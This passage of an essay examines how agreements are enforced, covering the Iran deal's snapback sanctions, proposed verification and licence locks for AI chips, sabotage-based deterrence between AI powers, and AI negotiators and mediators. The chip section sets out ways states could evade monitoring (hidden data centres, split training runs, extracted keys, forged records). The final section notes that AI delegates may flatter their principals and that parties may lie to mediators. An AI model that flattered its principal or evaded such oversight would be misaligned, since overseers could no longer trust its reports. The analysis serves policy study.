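France, for example, could make a complaint and then veto the resolution preserving Iran's sanctions relief. Russia and China had agreed in advance to a penalty they could not block. Stalling would not protect Iran, because the sanctions would return if no vote took place.

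The automatic sanctions could fall only on Iran. If Iran had complained to the Security Council about an American breach, the Council would have voted on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, and a veto would have restored the sanctions. In practice, Iran's remedy was to stop complying with the deal itself. The relief worked like a deposit that Iran could lose, and the United States had put up nothing comparable.

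### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018 and began a "maximum pressure" policy against Iran. According to France, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute process on 14 January 2020 but extended the discussions indefinitely three weeks later, according to a timeline by Iran Watch. The law firm Steptoe, in *Germany, France and the UK Begin the JCPOA's Dispute Resolution Mechanism Process*, noted that only the complaining party could notify the Security Council, which suggested that the United States could not trigger snapback if the Europeans chose not to.

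The United States tried to restore the UN sanctions anyway later that year. American officials argued that their country still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 names it as one and has no procedure for removing a name. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) gave three reasons why the attempt was unlawful: the United States had explicitly ended its participation; even if it were still a participant, it had not followed the required procedure; and a state that had walked out of the deal could not in good faith invoke its penalties. The other members of the Council and the remaining participants agreed that the United States was no longer a participant, and the UN sanctions stayed lifted.

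So the penalty was automatic only if other governments accepted that someone had validly triggered it. A smart contract with the same list of names would probably have accepted the American complaint. This would have been more predictable, but would also have let a government that had abandoned the deal destroy it for everyone else.

### The European trigger in 2025

Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had not let inspectors back into the damaged facilities. The three governments offered to support extending the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The expiry date gave them a reason to act before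 it passed, even if more time might have produced a better agreement.

On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that, according to Russia, covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those that had been bombed. France said Iran was still refusing to take concrete steps, such as disclosing the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the resolution to continue the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. But the nine opponents could not have imposed the same sanctions by an ordinary resolution, because Russia and China, which both voted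 for continued relief, could have vetoed it.

A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

### Was it valid?

Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. The Russian representative called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no legal or procedural grounds to use snapback. China blamed the American withdrawal, saying it had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and forced Iran to scale back its compliance. At the second vote, Iran's foreign minister called the procedure "legally void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

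The British representative replied that snapback required only a notification from a participant that believed there had been significant non-performance, which is close to the resolution's wording. But the deal also required the complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The Europeans had extended their dispute process indefinitely in 2020, so it was debatable whether they had exhausted it.

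Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. However, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned, so their argument works only if the European complaint was invalid. The deal gave no court or arbitrator the power to decide that. When the United States made a complaint in 2020, nearly all Council members rejected it and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Governments split over the European complaint in 2025, and each side has since acted on its own view of whether the sanctions returned.

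### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Restoring the sanctions was supposed to revive a Council committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report on violations. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) explains that disagreement over snapback prevented the Council from appointing the committee's chair. In March, June and July 2026, Russia and China forced votes on whether the Council could discuss the matter. They lost each vote 11 to two and could not use their vetoes, which do not apply to procedural decisions.

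In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the UN expert panel for a year, although 11 Security Council members voted in favour. The panel's members had never been approved. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported a US complaint that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia replied that the panel had no legal basis. France said it would study how to ensure that governments enforced the sanctions. The Associated Press mentioned the possibility of a monitoring team that includes the United States, Britain, France and Germany. A similar team took over monitoring of North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel there in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have little reason to accept its findings.

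Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, with or without a panel, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). If snapback was valid, this is legally correct, since members must carry out the Council's decisions. In practice, each government has to stop its own companies, banks and arms exporters from dealing with Iran. The United States has accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Western governments can impose their own financial penalties, such as exclusion from payment networks, but they could do that before snapback too.

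The snapback clause was designed to overcome Russian and Chinese vetoes. It removed their power to block the return of UN sanctions, but they could still refuse to enforce the sanctions, and they kept their ordinary veto over later Security Council decisions.

### Inspections after snapback

The return of sanctions has not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites. The sanctions did not cause the loss of access, which came before snapback. Inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Since then the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September.

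Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency is supposed to check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. Satellite images can show damaged buildings and blocked tunnels but not how much uranium is underground.

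Inspectors have also never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran's explanation resembles Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspections. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also wanted assurance that nobody would misuse information about its programme, and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for it. An inspector who located the missing uranium could reassure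 the world, but might also give an attacker a target. Iran is still legally obliged to admit inspectors, and a government hiding material for a weapon would give the same explanation. But more sanctions would not remove the danger that Iran would be bombed.

The Council also has no second automatic penalty. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

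Even before 2025, the size of the penalty made it awkward to use. Iran had said it would treat the return of any UN sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. So while Iran was still partly complying, triggering snapback risked ending that compliance. This may help explain why the Europeans waited more than five years after opening the dispute process to trigger it. Smaller penalties, each restoring one kind of sanction, might have been easier to apply early, though Iran's statement also covered partial sanctions.

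### Punishing the wrong party

Snapback depends on what the complaining state believes, and nobody has to confirm that the belief is true. If the complaint comes from a permanent member, the vote offers no protection against a mistake, because that member can veto continued relief. The earlier stages offer some protection by allowing 35 days for talks and another 30 for the complaining state to change its mind, but a government determined to bring back sanctions could wait. Before 2003, American officials wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons to hide, and a similar clause would have let them act on that belief.

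In 2025 the factual case against Iran was fairly strong. Britain counted more than 60 IAEA reports over six years documenting Iran's nuclear escalation, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Iran denied any breach, but China, in defending Iran, accepted that Iran had reduced its compliance and argued that the American withdrawal justified this. A clause that depends only on whether a participant believes there has been a breach cannot take such a justification into account.

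Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence. In the earlier escrow example, A could gain 25 by cheating and the contract had an even chance of detecting it, so a deposit above 50 was enough. If A also has a 20 per cent chance of losing the deposit when it complies, cheating raises that chance by only 30 percentage points, and the deposit has to exceed 25/0.3, or about 83. If A were as likely to lose the deposit by complying as by cheating, no deposit would be large enough. The American withdrawal similarly left Iran with much less reason to comply than the deal was meant to provide, because American sanctions returned while Iran was still keeping the limits. Iran could still lose its relief from UN sanctions if it broke them.

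Mistakes would also be hard to correct. Once the sanctions have returned, lifting them requires an ordinary resolution, and a permanent member that made a mistaken complaint could veto it. The negotiators could have made the restored sanctions lapse after a year unless the Council renewed them, but then Russia or China could have vetoed the renewal.

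## Locks and monitors for AI chips

A lock built into Iran's centrifuges might have physically stopped them from spinning, which UN sanctions could not do even though they could punish a breach. Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that prevent them from arming until someone enters a code. Many of the first locks went on weapons in Europe that allied forces would have used in a war. An allied officer or a thief who had one of these weapons could not set it off without the code.

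Some researchers want similar controls on the chips that train and run AI systems, but the comparison has limits. The American government owned the weapons, fitted the locks and kept the codes, whereas an AI agreement between rivals would need locks on chips that one side owns and the other distrusts. A bomb's lock also only has to check a code, while an AI chip's lock would have to distinguish drug research from work on a banned model, since the same chip can do both.

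### What inspectors would need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends building an agreement around compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Algorithms and data are harder to monitor because they take up very little space, as is electricity because it has countless other uses. The largest AI projects need thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors could limit their monitoring to those projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason to concentrate on large training runs. Nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well enough to write a workable ban on dangerous systems, so an agreement has to use the size of a training run as a proxy for its danger.

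Governments or companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what those chips have done. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking these declarations into four parts.

| What inspectors must confirm | How a state might cheat | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work really took place | Report a harmless training run instead of the real one | Recomputing samples, records signed by the chips |
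| The declared work obeys the rules | Submit a forbidden model and hope the tests miss the problem | Tests on secure hardware |
| Known data centres do no other large-scale work | Run a second, secret job | Power meters, taps on network cables |
| There are no hidden data centres | Build one with smuggled or unregistered chips | Registries, location checks, spying |

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of false reports but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system is about 30 per cent effective.

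### Finding the chips

A registry would give each advanced chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors would ask to see a random sample. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample can be small because the country doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Sampling would not detect chips that never entered the registry.

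Visiting chips to check their location is slow, so several proposals would do it remotely by timing a signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the method.

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the exchange took.
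4. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit set by the speed of light, because signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and the chip needs time to sign. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that an owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it seem nearer. A reply to Singapore within 4 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, since even light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner may have moved the chip or the connection may be bad.

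Using several servers narrows the area. In tests, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one Nvidia chip to within 79 km where servers were plentiful, and an older model to within 298 km where the nearest suitable server was farther away. This is usually enough to identify a country, though not always near a border. The timing shows only where the secret key is, so if someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. To make this harder, the paper's method also measures small timing differences inside the chip, which another chip does not reproduce.

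By late 2026 location checks had moved beyond the laboratory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses signal delays and other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a small share of the total, since Nvidia was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024 alone. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc,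 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the requirement marked a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips, such as inspections, company statements or timed signals. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress who supports the bill, that tracking was feasible. In November lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee in March gives the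 government up to a year to impose the requirement and mentions only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can bring missing chips back in time for it.

These measures are meant to keep American chips away from China, and they do not need China's consent. An agreement with China would have to cover Chinese chips as well. According to Lawfare, an American rule of January 2026 could let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. That implies expected Chinese production of roughly 450,000 chips, none of which would respond to Nvidia's servers.

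### Checking what the chips do

A chip that is where it should be might still be training a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early design for checking for this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough records to show how the training run it declared had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and watch the supply chain for anyone stockpiling untracked chips.

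Inspectors can test the records by repeating part of the work. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and saves the model after each. The inspectors pick 50 segments at random, or 0.5 per cent of the run. They repeat each one from the previous saved model, using the declared code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved model. They can't expect an exact match, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time. If the developer has faked a tenth of the segments, the chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge records that pass this test, so inspectors would need other tests too.

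Because the developer will not want to give a rival its model and code, Baker and colleagues suggest doing the repeated work in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the chips and make sure nobody tampers with them. The developer controls everything that leaves the building and lets out little more than the verdict, which makes the arrangement a form of structured transparency.

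Even if the declared training run is genuine, the site might also be hosting an undeclared one. To find it, inspectors could measure how much electricity the chips use and compare that with what the declared work should need. But these measurements are imprecise, and at a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent could hide the work of 5,000, which is enough for the kind of project the agreement is supposed to catch. Taps on the network cables might work better, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. However, tapping every connection between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around them.

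Chips could also record what they compute. Many already have secure boot, a feature meant to stop them from running unapproved system software. The approved software could sign a record of each job, listing the code and data used and the model produced. These records would describe the computation directly, so inspectors would not have to infer it from the power supply. Developers have released open-source software that produces a limited version of these records. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic using related security features.

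*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the monitor in a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case with one or more AI chips. All data and instructions going to or from the chips would pass through this processor, so it could check a claim about the chips' work and send out a signed answer without sending the underlying data. Ideally, anyone could inspect its design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explores how engineers might build such a processor, including by adding hardware to existing chips.

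The same processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by using a licence that expires. The chip would work at full speed for a fixed period and then slow down unless it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. Inspectors would issue the licence only after checking the chip's records to confirm that it had followed the rules. A hidden data centre would soon become useless because its owner could not show those records. Expiring licences are the closest equivalent to the lock on a nuclear weapon, and unlike inspections, they could stop a violation that nobody had noticed.

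Most of this hardware still needs a lot of research. Baker and colleagues think states could start sooner by getting information from people, through protected whistleblower channels, staff interviews and ordinary spying. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, any of whom might have revealed the project if it had been illegal. A government could make leaks less likely by using a small, loyal team, which would be easier if AI systems did more of the research.

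### Tampering, scattered chips and cheaper training

A government that wanted to defeat these controls could spend far more than an ordinary hacker. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely used Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and a competitor's technology for this kind of protection. Designers of AI chips also have a commercial reason to put speed before security. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would be cheaper to replace and could be much simpler. Even breakable devices would be adequate if tampering left visible marks and inspectors opened enough of them at random.

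Chips sold before an agreement would lack such devices, and there might be no reliable record of who owns them. Inspectors could trace many of them afterwards, but a state planning to cheat could hide some before the registry opened.

A developer can also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Suppose an agreement forbids secret projects using 10,000 chips or more, and inspectors check separately for hidden chips and for secret work on declared chips. A state with 6,000 hidden chips and 6,000 declared chips doing secret work would pass both checks while running a project with 12,000. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check. Inspectors would then look for 5,000 chips in each category, and a state that stayed below both thresholds could not reach 10,000 in total. Lower thresholds would also mean more inspections of people who have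 done nothing wrong, and they help only if inspectors can add up the small sites that belong to one project.

Progress in training efficiency is a more serious difficulty, because it weakens the agreement even if nobody cheats. Rules on AI often set thresholds by the total number of operations in a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models uses the same number. But Baker and colleagues note that AI systems need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today may take fewer in a year or two, and a treaty limiting training runs to that number would then allow it.

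A chip of the H100's generation does perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in a large training run, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, about 1,100 chips would be enough three years later. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they did, the rules would cover more universities and ordinary businesses, and the projects they were looking for would need fewer chips and be easier to hide.

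Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will last. They think verification should concentrate on the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has those capabilities. If governments needed longer, they could also restrict chip manufacture, at considerable cost. On this view, chip controls provide time that the world must use to become less vulnerable.

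### Who holds the keys

In 2025, after American politicians proposed location tracking but before Congress had passed any law, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over worries about hidden controls. According to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny*, Nvidia answered in English and Chinese that its chips contained no secret "backdoors" or "kill switches", and urged American lawmakers not to require them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that foreign buyers will abandon American technology if they think it is spying on them.

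A location check doesn't let anyone turn off a chip, but a Chinese data centre that installs American software to answer the check has to trust that the software does nothing else, now or after the next update. Both governments could instead agree on the design of a simple device to answer the check, publish that design, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. This would be much harder for an entire AI chip, whose designer wants to keep the details secret.

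Trust becomes far more urgent when licences expire. Suppose every advanced chip in the United States and China needs a new licence each month. If both governments have to sign it, either can shut down the other's AI systems by refusing, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan. If instead the chips keep working until both governments agree to stop them, a government caught cheating can keep its chips running by refusing to agree. Snapback's designers also had to decide what should happen when the parties disagree, and they chose to let the penalty take effect. Russia and China could tolerate that because the penalty fell on Iran, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept it for its own data centres.

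A third party could break the tie, but it would then be able to shut down both countries' AI systems, and both countries would have a strong incentive to bribe or threaten it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a more modest arrangement in which each government licenses its own chips while the other sees every licence request. Neither could disable the other's chips, but a hidden data centre would still need licences, and the rival could see those requests. This arrangement would detect violations without enforcing limits, and two nuclear powers might actually sign it.

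If most factories, hospitals and armies came to depend on AI, whoever held the licence keys for every chip could stop nearly all of them. The keyholder would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it were called something like a "technical secretariat".

### After a breach

Inspectors will often notice a discrepancy before they can prove a violation. A power meter's readings may not match the records because of a secret training run or because someone installed the meter badly. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly serious responses, in which inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand closer monitoring there, or have the chips paused for a time. Partial penalties would come later. The Iran deal gave the UN no comparable small penalties to apply. Refusing to cooperate would itself violate the chip agreement, whatever the state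 was hiding.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for a violation, since a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a government could use a company as cover. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that promptly reports a company is probably innocent, while one that fails to report a huge project in its own country is probably either involved or not looking.

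For a serious breach, the other parties could impose sanctions, stop exporting chips, withdraw from the agreement or, at the extreme, attack. A fast response matters more than it did at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union could still demolish the radar years after its discovery. A finished AI model can be copied to unmonitored places in hours, and no penalty will reliably get it back. If a forbidden run takes 100 days, inspectors have to detect it and governments have to act within that time.

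### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are unlikely to wait for a commission to decide. If one country seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the project. Because every government can expect this, all should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

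Their steps of escalation begin with spying. Hidden attacks come next, in which hackers or bribed employees spoil a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations. Missile strikes come later still, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

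Hendrycks and colleagues reject the main alternatives. They think a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect that an American project to build superintelligence first would be visible from space and would invite attack. They still want inspections, mostly to help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want governments to state in advance what they would attack and to build large data centres far from cities.

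The running example from Fearon's model shows what sabotage might add. B has 40 of a prize of 100 and can see that A will soon be strong enough to reduce its share to 10. A war now is worth 30 to B, so B may fight. Suppose that B can instead try to sabotage A's project at a cost of 3. Success leaves B with its 40, while failure leaves it with 10. With a chance of success *s*, sabotage is better than war if

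40*s* + 10(1 − *s*) − 3 > 30,

which requires *s* to exceed about 77 per cent. If sabotage is that reliable, it can replace a war. If it works only half the time, it is still much better for B than waiting, but a war is better than either. The figures also assume that A does not retaliate and that one success is enough. A would probably repair the damage and try again, so B would have to keep succeeding.

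Sabotaging a rival's AI project depends more on good intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A government that has just lost a city knows it was attacked and can then retaliate. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes, so the government must judge what an unfinished AI system will be able to do. Attacking too early could start a war over a harmless project, but waiting until the system is finished would achieve nothing. As training gets cheaper, projects become harder to detect and there are fewer large targets to attack.

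Hidden sabotage is also a rather poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs often fail on their own, so an attack may leave little trace. But a government that blames its own engineers for the failure learns nothing about its rival's determination. Hendrycks and colleagues also want every government's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with attacks that nobody notices.

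Katzke and Futerman (2024) had warned of escalation in *The Manhattan Trap* before the proposal appeared. They argued that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, nuclear-armed rivals would have good reason to attack first. These rivals might wrongly think they could limit the attack to data centres and chip factories.

Katzke and Futerman draw a different conclusion from almost the same premises. They compare the situation to the stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Since a race could end in war or in an AI that nobody controls, each state would rather both held back than try to win, and it races only because it expects the other to. If so, verification might be enough without a threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues think some governments would risk racing anyway, so a treaty would fail without that threat. Much depends on how likely leaders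 think they are to lose control of the AI. A leader might race if they put the risk at 1 in 100, but probably not at 1 in 3.

Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be easier because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This may have been too hopeful, because the leading companies train their most capable models to sell them, and the projects that would most worry a rival may be ordinary commercial ones. Inspectors would then have to judge what the next model could do, and a saboteur would have to make the same judgement with less information.

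Deterrence by sabotage would leave the world without a central ruler who could tax countries or settle their disputes. Each government would decide for itself when to act, and the threat would be meant to stop any of them from becoming supreme. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they say it may only postpone superintelligence. They suggest that governments could make the standoff more stable with "joint off-switches", which would be safer than relying on hackers and missiles. But if Washington and Beijing shared such switches for the world's largest data centres, every other country would be subject to their decisions.

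## AI negotiators and mediators

Before the United States and China could share an off-switch, they would have to agree on who could use it and when. Chip locks, inspections and automatic sanctions help governments keep an agreement, but the governments have to reach one first, and according to Fearon both sides have reason to bluff while they negotiate. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes giving much of the negotiating to AI systems, which might find complicated agreements in minutes.

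### Delegates and mediators

In Forethought's design, each party has an AI delegate. The delegate learns what its principal (the person or organisation it represents) wants by reading background documents and asking about anything important that remains unclear. It then negotiates on its own, checking back only on major questions it can't confidently answer. At the end it brings back a proposal and explains how hard it would be to get more.

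The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, which is another AI system. Each side can tell the mediator things it would never tell the other side. The mediator keeps these secrets, searches for deals that everyone would like, and proposes them.

Suppose two countries dispute a fishing ground and a port. The first values the fishing ground at 70 points and the port at 30, and the second values them the other way round. Each gets 50 points if they split both equally, but 70 if each takes the one it prefers. Neither wants to admit which one it cares less about, because it hopes to get something in return for giving it up. An AI mediator that heard both admissions in private could propose the trade. A good diplomat would probably find this trade too, but 40 issues that could each go either way allow more than a trillion possible packages, too many for a person to compare one by one.

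Forethought admits that parts of this are difficult. High-stakes talks need better security than is possible today. Nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's best interests instead of telling the principal what they want to hear. The parties will also sometimes benefit from lying to the mediator.

In the running example, A would accept anything above 50 of the prize of 100, and B anything above 30. A mediator that split the remaining 20 equally would give A 60 and B 40. If A exaggerates and claims to need 60, it gets 65. But if both exaggerate, with A claiming to need 65 and B 45, the claims add up to 110 and the mediator reports that no deal exists, although both would have accepted 60 and 40.

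### The price of private information

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator can remove this problem entirely. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them. Both take part voluntarily and say whatever serves them best, and the mediator adds no money. The buyer's possible values also overlap with the seller's possible costs, which means nobody can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile (*Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, 2021). Under these conditions, some trades that would benefit both sides will not happen.

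Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, the gains would average 1/6. If the mediator charged the buyer the seller's stated cost and paid the seller the buyer's stated value, neither could improve their own price by lying. But with a value of 0.7 and a cost of 0.4, the mediator would collect 0.4 and pay out 0.7. Its losses would average 1/6, the same as the gains from trade. This is the sense in which *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) calls efficient trade impossible unless an outside planner covers some of the losses.

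Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size *x* has probability density 1 − *x*, so the average gain is

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64,

which is about 84 per cent of 1/6.

| | Every worthwhile trade happens | Best rule without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a trade** | 50% | 28% |
| **Average gain** | 1/6 (0.167) | 9/64 (0.141) |
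| **Average subsidy** | 1/6 | 0 |

About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones. One way to carry out the rule is to have both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A buyer with a value of 0.60 does best by offering about 0.48, and a seller with a cost of 0.40 does best by asking about 0.52, so they don't trade and they miss a gain of 0.20.

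Other distributions of values and costs can be worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule always secures at least half of the full gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

Faster or cleverer negotiators don't change these numbers. With AI, negotiating can take very little time and effort, which could lead to many small deals that nobody now has time for. But bargaining would not be frictionless, because each side would still gain from being less than fully truthful. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews trading systems from auction floors to AI agents and reaches a similar conclusion about such impossibility results, that "only their cost moves".

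AI might do more by changing the conditions the theorem assumes. A mediator that could inspect a seller's accounts would not have to take the seller's word about costs. The problem also disappears if the gains are obviously large. If everyone knows that the value is above 0.6 and the cost below 0.4, a price of 0.5 suits every buyer and seller, and nobody has to reveal anything. The abundance Drexler describes could help rivals in this way, because even without knowing each other's exact limits, they would know that a deal was better than a fight.

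### Tests of mediators and negotiators

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known early test of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the test, which didn't involve bargaining, people in small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the draft with the best predicted support. The system then revised the draft in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

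Forethought cites this experiment to argue that AI facilitation of group decisions is already fairly feasible. But the members gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Exaggerating an opinion might have shifted the wording slightly, whereas a seller who successfully exaggerates a cost gets more money.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run from MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first published results covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the final version, published in June 2026, covered more than 180,000.

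Friendly, sympathetic agents reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on different issues, these agents also earned more for themselves on average. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents did, and domineering agents got more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win ruthlessly, without regard to fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did poorly even by the standard of winning.

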